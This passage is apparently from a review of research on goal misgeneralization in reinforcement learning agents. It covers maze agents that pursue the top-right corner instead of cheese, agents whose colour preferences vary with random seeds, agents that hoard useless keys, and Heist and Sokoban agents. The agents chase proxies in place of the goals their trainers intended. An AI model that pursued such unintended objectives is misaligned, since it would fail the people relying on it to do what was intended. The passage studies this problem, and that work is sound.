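Grietzer replied that several channels carry the cheese's position, and that each seems to start a slightly different computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. He sees each channel as a perceptual gate to one of these computations. If the channels only recorded a belief, there would be less reason for them to affect the mouse's behaviour differently.

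Another member of the team replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese. On this definition, changing where the network represents the cheese is one way to change the mouse's motivation. Any motivation must eventually reduce to operations that don't individually look like motivation, so channel 55 marking only a position on its own is no objection.

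The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simpler operations but thought the distinction still mattered for control, because editing a belief in a more capable agent that makes complicated plans would not reliably produce a particular kind of behaviour. The reader would reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent that allow such control, if any exist. The team agreed that such editing was not a practical way to steer very advanced AI, and said they were more interested in understanding how motivations form.

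The reader's distinction fits the experiments better. Changing channel 55 changes where the mouse goes, but either a false belief or a redirected motivation would have this effect. To isolate a motivation, an edit would have to change how the mouse responds to the cheese while the network still represents the cheese's position. For example, the mouse might avoid cheese that it still locates correctly. Subtracting the cheese vector doesn't clearly do this, because it mostly works like hiding the cheese. A probe trained to read the cheese's position from later layers could test whether the network still represents it after the subtraction.

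But Grietzer's point shows that the channels represent the cheese in a way that influences the mouse's moves, and aren't a neutral record that the rest of the network uses in a single way. This is stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues had for their language model, whose moves changed only when they altered every layer.

The evidence is less complete for the corner, the target the mouse is supposed to have wrongly learned. The eleven channels track the intended objective, and Mini and colleagues did not identify any that track the corner. The top-right vector can strengthen the attraction to the corner, but it does not show which part of the network normally produces that attraction.

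### What later work adds

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) tested the same network by putting the mouse in an open room of 15 by 15 squares. If the top-right corner were a destination, the mouse should head for it from anywhere in the room. Without cheese, the mouse clearly preferred that corner only when it was near other edges and corners, and it had no distinct direction in the middle. With cheese, it changed course only when the cheese was nearby. The cheese's effect on the network's activations was also much smaller once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

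The study also trained probes to detect from the activations whether there was cheese in the room. In most layers they were almost always right, wherever the mouse was, and at the output they were still 90% accurate. In the layer where Mini and colleagues found the cheese-tracking channels, a single activation was enough for high accuracy. This supports the earlier finding, but the test was fairly easy because two pictures with the mouse in the same place could differ only in the cheese.

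The network registers the cheese at any distance, but the mouse pursues it only when it is nearby. A belief that there is cheese is therefore not enough to motivate the mouse, and something else, such as distance, determines how strongly the cheese attracts it. Probes could read the distance between mouse and cheese almost perfectly from 10,000 activations in the middle layer, and a later layer encoded it more compactly. This shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses it, and the study notes that its evidence is correlational.

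The open room also weakens the idea that the corner is a stable target, but only somewhat, because every training maze had corridors and an open room may be too unfamiliar for the mouse to show what it has learned. The network's architecture could also explain the result. A convolutional filter has the same weights everywhere in the picture, so before the fully connected layers the network can detect position mainly from the picture's edges. If the mouse's tendency to go to the corner depends on nearby walls and corridors, the mouse would lose that tendency in the middle of an empty room.

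In ordinary mazes, the mouse's tendency to head for the top right doesn't depend on cheese. When Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, the unedited mouse was still most likely to visit squares near the route to that corner. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) describe a similar bias in a maze-solving network, which moved towards the top-right corner even without an explicit goal. They identify walls and pathways as the basic features behind its decisions. If the same holds for the 5 by 5 mouse, "follow the corridors that lead up and right" may describe its attraction to the corner better than "get to the corner".

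Dedicated channels for a target may not be typical of such agents. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a smaller network trained on Heist, another Procgen game. The agent has to collect up to three coloured keys in a fixed order before it can reach a gem. The same channels responded to all the objects, with a different level of activation for each, rather than each object having its own channels. A network with only one object to find may have room for dedicated channels, while one with several objects reuses them. But the two networks also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

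The thesis also warns that an edit can reliably redirect an agent without using the mechanism the agent normally uses to choose its target. Most of the single-location edits that worked on the Heist network needed activations above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The same doubt applies to the +5.5 in channel 55, which the team tuned by hand on one maze to strengthen the effect. It applies less to the swapping experiments, which used values the network had produced for real mazes. So although the retargeting results are more striking, the swapping experiments are better evidence that the mouse normally uses the eleven channels to choose its moves.

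## Colour or shape: a preference that depends on pixels and random seeds

The agent in the maze with coloured shapes, unlike the mouse trained on cheese, couldn't rely on where its target used to be, so a direction habit or location bias can't explain where it goes. That leaves open what it learned to look for.

In the preprint the target was a yellow gem, but for the conference version Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. They described its behavioural objective as navigating to the yellow object and reported that the behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a training run (here, the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on).

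The 89% leaves out runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The paper mentions no matching correction for runs in which the gem lay on the way to the line. In those runs, an agent heading for the line would have reached the gem first, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

### Targets one to four pixels in size

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same result with several seeds. They then noticed that the agent saw very little detail. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network, so a square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that survived were one to four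 coloured pixels. The line and the gem were also slightly different yellows, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

If the red line is invisible, going to the gem is no evidence of a preference for colour over shape. If the line was invisible in half of the 102 runs and the agent went to the gem in all of those, it must have chosen the gem in 78% of the other half to reach 89% overall. That would still show some preference, even on this unfavourable assumption, but the evidence would come from about 50 runs, and a line and a gem of a few pixels hardly differ in shape.

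Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze, fixed at 5 by 5 squares and without padding, in which the shapes stay visible. They redrew the line and the gem in the eight colours made by setting red, green and blue to either 0 or 255. They removed dead ends so that the agent can always reach either object without crossing the other, and a test game ends when the agent reaches one of them. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million games.

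They measured preference and capability separately:

- **Preference** is the share of games in which the agent reaches a given object first. An agent that was heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object along the way in about 20% of games, so they treat 80% as a full preference.
- **Capability** is the average number of steps a game lasts. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and an agent moving at random about 96. An average can mislead, since an agent that gets stuck in a minority of levels could have a mean of 200 and a median of 4, but they rarely saw this.

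The first 100 agents differed only in their seeds. Each trained for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds, then played the same 1,000 new levels. When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but were just as competent.

The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their competence. The description "goes to the yellow object" fit most of these agents in the first test but was wrong for many of them in the second.

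### How a single threshold can look like a preference for yellow

The network receives the picture as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is (255, 255, 0), which is full red, full green and no blue. On a black background, (0, 0, 0), an agent could find the yellow line every time by reading only the green grid and heading for any spot with a value above 128. It would do equally well by reading only the red grid, or by requiring both values to be high, though only the last of these rules detects yellow.

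The table shows where each rule would send the agent at test, ignoring the maze walls, which also have colours. In a tie, both objects pass the threshold, so the agent's choice depends on something else, such as distance or shape.

| Choice offered | Green above 128 | Red above 128 | Both above 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line (255, 0, 0) or yellow gem (255, 255, 0) | Gem | Tie | Gem |
| Green line (0, 255, 0) or yellow gem | Tie | Gem | Gem |
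| Blue line (0, 0, 255) or yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line or green line | Green line | Red line | Detects neither |

In the original test (first row), an agent that reads only green behaves exactly like one that detects yellow. They behave differently in the second and fourth rows.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each agent learned to detect the line through a particular colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. On their account, agents that preferred the green line to the gem used the green channel, and those that preferred the gem used the red one.

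But a threshold alone would not make an agent prefer the green line, because the line and the gem are equally bright in the green channel. An agent that regularly chooses the line is probably responding to its shape, since in that channel the green line looks just like the line from training. Such an agent would detect objects by colour and choose between them by shape. The thresholds also don't explain why a blue line disrupted some agents, since the gem was still visible.

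The researchers suspected that the textured backgrounds had favoured one colour channel, because the textures are not equally bright in red, green and blue. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the red line against the gem and the green line against the gem became much more alike. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The agents that preferred red lost some competence, while those that preferred green did not. The researchers suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse may be responsible.

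### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the kind they trained on. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. A colour detector makes a simple example. Scale the brightness values to run from 0 to 1, and let the detector score each object as

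score = *w*ᴿ × red + *w*ᴳ × green

If training requires only that the yellow line scores 1, the weights must satisfy *w*ᴿ + *w*ᴳ = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. The yellow gem also scores 1 under all of them, but the red line scores *w*ᴿ and the green line scores *w*ᴳ, so their scores depend on which solution training finds. If *w*ᴿ = 0 and *w*ᴳ = 1, the agent values the green line as much as the gem and ignores the red line. If *w*ᴿ = 1.5 and *w*ᴳ = −0.5, it prefers the red line to the gem and may even avoid the green line.

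The model also predicts that the agents that most prefer green lines to red ones will be those that most prefer the gem to the red line. The gem beats the red line by 1 − *w*ᴿ, which equals *w*ᴳ, and the green line beats the red line by *w*ᴳ − *w*ᴿ, which equals 2*w*ᴳ − 1, so both margins grow with *w*ᴳ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the prediction on their 100 black-background agents and found an *R*² of 0.56, meaning that one preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the other. They had expected a stronger relationship.

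One agent, Agent-8894 (the number is its seed), clearly breaks the pattern by preferring the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. No pair of colour weights produces this order, because ranking the red line above the gem requires *w*ᴿ to be above 1, which makes *w*ᴳ negative and puts the green line last. The researchers suggest that this agent may have learned the line's shape, along with a weaker preference for green.

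Another 100 agents were trained to reach a red line on a black background. Red appears in only one channel, so the researchers expected no arbitrary choice and no misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two, which the researchers could not explain.

Negative weights might explain this. The red line was bright in red and dark in green, so "red and not green" worked as well in training as "red". An agent that learned "red and not green" would go to the red gem. An agent that uses only the red channel would find both objects equally bright and could choose the line by its shape. Another test of the same agents gives some support for this explanation. Some agents reached a red line before a blue or green one in more than 80% of games, which is more often than even a full preference for red should produce, so they seem to have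 been avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that they may perceive it as a wall.

### What one trained agent shows

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading feature improves the training score. For example, a system that diagnoses skin lesions scores better if it uses the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. Two models trained the same way should then share this defect. With underspecification, they can score equally well in training but behave differently outside it. Retraining with another random seed therefore helps distinguish the two problems. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

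An earlier study had found the same for colour and shape in image classifiers. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed a network a new object and recorded whether it matched the object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. It chose by shape 68% of the time on photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time on pictures from the web. The strength of this bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seeds, and even during one network's training, while their accuracy stayed nearly the same.

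Agreement between seeds doesn't show that training determined the goal. Langosco and colleagues describe CoinRun and the mazes as underspecified too, yet their agents behaved consistently across seeds, presumably because the network's inductive biases favoured the same solution each time. In the coloured-shapes maze, changing only the background made the seeds diverge more. The claim that agents trained this way prefer yellow is about a training process, so supporting it requires many seeds and several test colours. The detailed findings about the mouse trained on cheese come mostly from one network, so they too may not hold for other seeds.

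A few retrained agents won't reveal rare behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three channels, which gives training more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for unusual agents:

- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An agent that relied on the blue channel would do this, since yellow contains no blue.
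- Agent-1278 had a very strong preference for blue lines and broke down when it had to choose between a red and a green one. This also suggests reliance on blue, but then it should have matched Agent-439 in the test with the white gem.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.
- Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. The researchers put this circle down to chance, since all its preferences were between 45% and 50%.

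If a behaviour appears in one run out of 512, someone who trains five agents has about a 1% chance of seeing it and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance. However, the researchers searched for outliers across many measures, and such a search will usually find some agent that is unique in some respect. Agent-439 was tested on 1,000 levels at a time, so its strong preference is not sampling noise, but the rate of one in 512 is only a rough estimate.

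### A crude detector can still guide a real pursuit

These results are compatible with the agents having a goal. An agent that finds its target by a brightness value in the green channel may still pursue whatever it finds, much as a person might look for a friend in a crowd by her red coat. In the simplified maze, the agents reached a randomly placed object in about 4 steps, which a fixed habit of movement could not do. The reanalysis therefore mainly changes the description of the target, from "yellow object" to something like "bright patch in the green channel".

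The evidence for pursuit is still limited, because a 5 by 5 maze without dead ends takes little navigation. A simple rule of stepping towards the bright patch and going round any wall would probably do nearly as well as a planned route. Some agents also needed only 38 steps on average when both objects were invisible, against 96 for random movement, so they had a way of searching that didn't depend on seeing a target. Agent-9510, from the white-line group, lost much of its competence when the maze contained two white lines, although an agent that pursued white lines should do at least as well with two as with one.

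Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have better evidence that agents of this kind rank their targets consistently. They trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, in some cases followed by a second object. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been a target in training, and played 100 games per pair. They gave every object a score *s* for each agent, and assumed that

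*P*(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ))).

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73%, and the first over the third 88%. No set of scores can fit an agent whose preferences are circular. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

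Agents usually preferred shape to colour, the reverse of the original result, but this depended on the features they were trained on. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects. Agents later trained on a second target kept some of their preference for the first.

A coherent goal requires a stable ranking of objects, and these agents nearly have one. But any detector that gives each object a fixed score, like the one with two colour weights, produces a stable ranking without any planning. Brown and Young also averaged over mazes, which would hide a preference that changes with the layout, as the cheese-trained mouse's does.

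Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, a serious gap given the 2023 results. But a model that predicted preferences from the training history alone got the direction right in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how they treated games in which the agent reached neither object. Seeds therefore can't have reversed most preferences in these mazes. Their red, green and blue each occupy a single channel, so their agents never faced the choice between two channels that a yellow target creates.

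## Agents that collect several kinds of object

In most of the experiments so far, the agent had one object to reach in each level. When a game contains several kinds of object, the agent also has to choose which to go for next, and it can choose badly even if it recognises every object. Keys and chests was the first of the original cases to involve this problem.

### Why gather keys that open nothing?

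An agent that has picked up *k* keys in a level with *c* chests can open at most min(*k*, *c*) chests. Koch and colleagues trained their agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so each key let it open one more chest. In a test level with ten keys and five chests, a sixth key doesn't let the agent open any more chests, but it goes out of its way to get one.

If collecting the surplus keys takes 30 extra steps, the discount of 0.999 per step lowers the reward for the last chest by only about 3%. The agent loses far more reward when it spends the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory display, because the remaining chests then stay shut.

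Koch and colleagues published only a curve of the agent's average return, not how often either of these things happens. The return is much lower on the test levels, and detours can explain little of that gap. Most of it must come from chests that the agent could have opened but didn't, or from test levels that had fewer chests to open.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes the agent as valuing keys more highly than chests. The agent can't value *having* keys above everything, because opening a chest uses up a key and it still opens chests. It might value picking them up. But a simpler rule, "approach anything in the picture that looks like a key", would also make it collect surplus keys and chase the keys shown in the inventory display. An agent that valued picking up keys would chase the display only if it mistook the keys there for keys in the maze.

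Under the simple rule, the agent should get stuck at the display nearly every time it clears the maze of keys, because the only keys left in the picture are those in the display. But Koch and colleagues saw this only occasionally. Perhaps the agent learned in training to ignore the few keys it was carrying, but not the longer row that it builds up at test. Staying stuck also doesn't show that the agent is strongly attracted to the display. The network has no memory, so if the agent heads for the display at one step, it will see almost the same picture at the next and probably make the same choice.

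Another explanation is that the agent never learned to compare the keys it holds with the chests that remain. This is very likely true, since training never required the comparison. It explains why the agent doesn't stop collecting keys, but not what attracts it to the next one. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Jack Koch's username) presented the same results on a forum for AI safety researchers, where a reader suggested the objective "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". An agent with this objective wouldn't need to count, and in training it would have earned every available reward, only slightly late. The objective would explain why the agent collects surplus keys, but not why it chases the display.

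Three changes to the test levels would help separate these explanations:

- **A key sealed behind walls.** An agent that values picking up keys, and can find its way around, should leave this one alone and open the chests. An agent that approaches anything resembling a key should get stuck beside it.
- **A chest next to the agent and a surplus key further and further away.** An agent that weighs keys against chests should at some distance open the chest first. An agent with a fixed order should always go for the key first.
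- **An inventory display in a different corner.** If the look of the keys attracts the agent, it should now get stuck in the new corner.

The forum proposal on which Koch and colleagues based the game also suggested writing two programs by hand, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that does the same for chests, and seeing which of them the trained agent resembles more. This test would measure the failure, but it wouldn't show whether the agent values keys, because an agent that follows a rule of approaching the nearest key would behave much like an efficient key collector.

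A commenter on the proposal expected the failure mainly in agents that have a memory and see only a small window around themselves. The commenter argued that an agent with a view of the whole maze would more easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which also works when keys are plentiful. Koch and colleagues trained an agent without memory, and it still gathered surplus keys.

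### Keys in a fixed order

In Heist, the Procgen game that Koch and colleagues adapted, the agent uses up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks on its way to the gem. The Cape Town thesis on this game studied a network with 5 convolutional layers instead of the full-size network's 15. The smaller network trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, because it did not learn the game from a fixed set of a few hundred.

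The researchers then built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one object in each arm. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in about 93% of runs. As in keys and chests, the agent is still attracted to objects that were useful only for reaching something else, even when they have no use. The Heist agent also has a nearly fixed order of preference, which we would expect of a coherent goal. But this order matches the order of the steps in training, so it may be a learned sequence rather than a ranking of how much the agent values each object.

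To see how the network keeps track of its place in the sequence, the researchers followed its activations through whole games. Activations were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around that spot rose to nearly zero. The researchers call this spatial gating. In one channel of the fourth layer, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects.

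They tested whether the agent depends on these marks by setting the activations to zero over three arms of the cross. The maze did not change and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it always went to the fourth arm. When they shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent avoided the zeroed arms regardless of which objects were in them. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior.

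So the marks influence where the agent goes, and they concern places more than particular objects. They disappear when a place no longer matters, which makes them closer to a motivation than a bare record of an object's position would be. However, an object also disappears from the picture when the agent collects it. Zeroing an arm might make the network treat that arm as finished or as empty. Probing later layers for the hidden object could help show which.

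A cruder edit, adding the same number to every activation in a layer, gave the most surprising result. In the fourth layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key in 52%. The agent could still find its way through the maze, though with the largest changes it more often collected nothing.

Spatial gating explains the switch to green fairly well. The activations rise as the game goes on, so raising them all makes them resemble those from a later stage. If the rise from −12.6 to −0.8 were split equally among the three keys, each key would add about 3.9. Adding 4.8 would then bring the activations roughly to their normal level after the blue key, when green comes next.

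The explanation doesn't cover the red key, which should need an even larger addition rather than a subtraction. In the second layer, adding 0.3 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs, so even the direction of the shift depends on the layer. The researchers suspect some kind of wraparound effect and say it is hard to predict which value will lead to which object. The zeroing experiment is better evidence of how the agent normally chooses, because zero is within these activations' normal range.

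### Shared channels and sparse autoencoders

The mouse's network has channels that follow the cheese, but the deeper layers of the Heist network use the same channels for every object. To show this, the researchers recorded a single run through a T-shaped maze and, at each step, swapped the object at the end of the arm between the three keys and the gem. A channel's average activation rose and fell in much the same way for all four objects, but at a different level for each. The curves for different objects had an average correlation of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

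Channels can also look shared because a network with few channels may pack several unrelated features into each one. Sparse autoencoders can help separate these features. They are small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the Heist network had separate detectors for the blue and the green key, mixed together in its channels, a sparse autoencoder should be able to recover them.

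The researchers trained five autoencoders on each of the third and fourth layers, giving each autoencoder four times as many features as its layer has channels. Like the original channels, a single feature could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on how strongly the researchers activated it. When they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for the fourth layer and 102% for the third, so a failure to capture what the network uses does not explain why one feature covers several objects. The researchers conclude that the network uses the level of activation to mark which object is next.

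In the first layer, however, five channels each detected blue keys with an accuracy above 90%, five did the same for red keys and three for the gem. The network therefore starts with specialised detectors and merges them by the second layer. The contrast with the mouse applies only to the deeper layers, where the mouse's cheese-tracking channels are.

Probes on each layer only partly fit the researchers' summary, in which the network first identifies its target and then plans the route. Probes could read the next object with 99.3% accuracy in the third layer, and their accuracy fell to chance by the last layer. But they could already read the direction of the next move with 63.6% accuracy in the third layer, and this fell to 51.7% in the fourth and later reached only 67.3%. Most of the findings also come from a single saved version of one network. Spatial gating appeared in other versions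 too, but the roles of individual channels changed during training.

### Cheese in an open room

The Heist agent pursues one object at a time and moves on after collecting it. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* began with the hypothesis that the mouse also switches targets, heading broadly for the upper right and responding to cheese only when close to it, as shard theory would suggest.

The author tested it on the 5 by 5 mouse in the empty room, placing cheese in each corner and near the centre. In every position, the cheese changed the mouse's moves only when the mouse was close to it.

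The author also predicted how the network would produce this effect. Probes should detect the cheese in the early layers, but fail in the later ones when the mouse was far away, because the network would have dropped the information by then. That prediction failed, since the probes worked almost everywhere. Next, the author measured how strongly the cheese changes each layer at different distances. For a layer with *n* activations, the measure is

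size of change = ‖**a** − **b**‖ / √*n*,

where **a** and **b** are the layer's activations with and without cheese. Dividing by √*n* makes layers of different sizes comparable. In the early layers, the change was about the same at every distance. In the later ones it grew as the mouse came closer, most of all in the fully connected layer that follows the convolutional ones.

Besides being correlational, the study covers only one network and one room size. The author takes the results as support for the claim that straight-line distance to the cheese matters in addition to walking distance, but the two are hard to separate in an open room because both grow as the mouse moves away. Cheese that is three squares across and four down is seven steps away and five squares in a straight line, with no walls to make the walk longer.

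The proposed strategy, in which the mouse generally heads for the corner and then responds to nearby cheese, is also hard to reconcile with the empty room, where the mouse showed no clear direction in the middle. The claim that cheese matters only at short range has better support. It is still unclear whether the effect of cheese switches on at a certain distance or changes gradually. A plot of the probability of moving towards the cheese against distance would show a step if it switches on and a slope if it changes gradually.

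### One target after another

Brown and Young studied a different kind of choice, between the target an agent is training on now and one from earlier in its training. They trained one agent on each of twelve objects, which combined three colours (black, blue and red) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents.

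Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. In these runs, the maze contained only the current target, so agents were not penalized in the second stage for still being attracted to the first target. Some later analyses used another 190 agents, trained with a distractor object in the maze in at least one stage.

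One might expect an agent to behave erratically when it meets unfamiliar objects, or to pursue whatever it trained on last. Brown and Young found neither. Besides the lasting preference for the first target, they found these patterns:

- A feature that both targets shared gained value, and the new feature of the second target then gained much less than it otherwise would have. An agent that had trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one that had trained only on the red cross.
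- The order of the targets mattered when they shared a feature, and had no strong effect when they didn't.
- Agents that had trained on more different features pursued more objects, although agents typically left most objects alone.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young proposed a model called latent policy gradients. An object's score is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training on a target raises those values until the target's score reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, that level is 1, all values start at 0, and the target's two features share each increase equally. If the target's score is *v* before a training stage, each feature gains (1 − *v*)/2 during that stage.

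| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When training moves from the red cross to the red diamond, the diamond already scores 0.5 because it is red. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and the diamond shape. Training never lowers the value of the cross shape, so the agent now values crosses more than diamonds. It would even prefer the old red cross, which scores 1.25, to its current target, which scores 1. If the two targets share no feature, the second starts from 0, and all four features end at 0.5 whichever target comes first.

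The real model lets some features count for more than others, and lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to the choices of all 298 agents. With the fitted values, and ignoring a small starting value, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the target's score and a red ring only 25%. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond 42% and a red ring 47%. These scores match the preferences of the two agents, the first for crosses and the second for red objects. The match isn't an independent test, because the 298 agents included these two.

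A fairer test is to compare the model with simpler ones. The table gives the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

| Prediction | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Last target only | 0.204 |
| All targets, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| All targets in order | 0.151 |
| A separate score for every object and agent, fitted to the choices themselves | 0.092 |

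The model that considers only the last target does clearly worse, so these agents have not simply replaced one goal with another. Accounting for the order of the targets adds very little overall, though order matters for targets that share a feature. Brown and Young also fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. Its predictions had a mismatch of 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the model that considers only the last target.

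The agents' choices therefore look more like a mixture of everything they trained on than like one goal. Their nearly stable ranking of objects comes from adding up the values of each object's features, so the top-ranked object may be one that training never rewarded. In the simplified model, training on a red cross and then a blue diamond would give the red diamond and the blue cross the same score as the two targets.

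It is harder to tell a mixture from a switch, because each preference is an average over 100 mazes. Suppose an agent goes to object A in 73 of 100 mazes and to object B in the rest. It might choose at random with those odds, or it might always go to A unless B is much closer. Distance should matter to these agents, since taking ten steps loses as much reward as reaching the target earns. Placing the same two objects at controlled distances could show whether the choice changes gradually or abruptly. Examining the agent's moves after its first step would also help, as it would for the mouse beyond the decision square.

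## What stronger evidence of a goal looks like in other agents

An average over 100 mazes can't show whether an agent weighs its targets against each other or switches between them. Researchers can learn more by changing how hard each target is to reach, where the agent starts and which routes are open, and by looking for a plan inside the network. Much of this evidence comes from agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Researchers have run only some of these tests on the agents from the original cases.

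### Four tests and what they would show

If an agent takes a detour to reach an object, that is evidence that the object is its goal. Researchers could test for this in CoinRun by putting the coin at the end of a side passage that leads back to the left, and lengthening the passage from level to level. Twenty extra steps lower the value of a reward by only about 2% at the training discount, so an agent whose goal was the coin should take the detour, whereas an agent with only a habit of moving right should ignore the passage however short it is. If the agent took short passages and skipped long ones, the length at which it stopped taking them would show how strongly the coin attracts it.

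A detour doesn't show that an agent ranks its targets, since the agent in keys and chests may be following a simple rule when it goes out of its way for surplus keys. Researchers can test for a ranking by moving one of two objects closer until the agent's choice changes.

Starting the same agent in different places shows whether its trade-offs stay the same. Suppose the route between the cheese and the corner is 20 steps long, and researchers start the mouse on each square of it in turn. If the mouse chooses the cheese only when it is at least six steps nearer than the corner, it should go to the cheese from up to seven steps away and to the corner from anywhere farther. Because the mouse's moves are partly random, the probability of choosing the cheese should fall steadily with distance from it. If the mouse preferred the cheese from three steps away, the corner from five and the cheese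 again from nine, no fixed values for the cheese and the corner would fit its choices.

For the CoinRun agent, the equivalent test is to start it on either side of a coin. If it fetched a coin three squares to its right but ignored one three squares to its left, that would suggest a habit of moving right. But the agent never saw a coin in the left half of the picture during training, so it might instead ignore the coin because it doesn't recognise it there.

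Blocking an agent's usual route tests whether it can find another way to the same place. This is hard to do with the mouse, because its mazes have no loops and a wall across the only route cuts off the target. The mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* would suit the test better because their wall blocks are placed at random, which usually leaves several routes open. The paper's training adversary can already add a wall, remove one or move the mouse without moving the cheese, but the paper uses these edits only to produce training levels.

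Even so, the mouse could pass this test without having much of a goal. It has no memory and sees the whole maze at every step, so a maze with an added wall is just another new maze, and it has solved many of those. The test is harder for the CoinRun agent, which would have to go left to get round an obstacle, and for an agent with a memory, which may already have chosen a route when the wall appears.

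An internal plan would be the most direct evidence of a goal. For the mouse, researchers would have to be able to read from the network, while the mouse is still at the start, which way it will turn at a junction ten steps later. They would also have to be able to change that turn by editing the plan, without changing where the network represents the cheese. The plan's end point would show what the mouse is heading for before it gets there. If the CoinRun agent only moves right and dodges obstacles, it should have no such end point, and a probe should be able to predict its moves only a short way ahead.

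### Planning in agents that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each box stands on a target square. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. Researchers often use the game to study planning because short-sighted moves can be impossible to undo.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a successful Sokoban agent in 2019. It is model-free, meaning it has no separate component that predicts how the game will respond to a move. Its memory is a stack of grids that match the board square by square, and the network updates it three times before each move, in steps called ticks. The agent solves more levels when it has to stand still for a few steps at the start, which suggests it uses the time to plan. But learned heuristics might also benefit from extra time.

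Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of this design for 250 million steps on levels with four boxes and four targets. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them in choosing what to do. Around the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another agent of the same design, with 1.29 million parameters.

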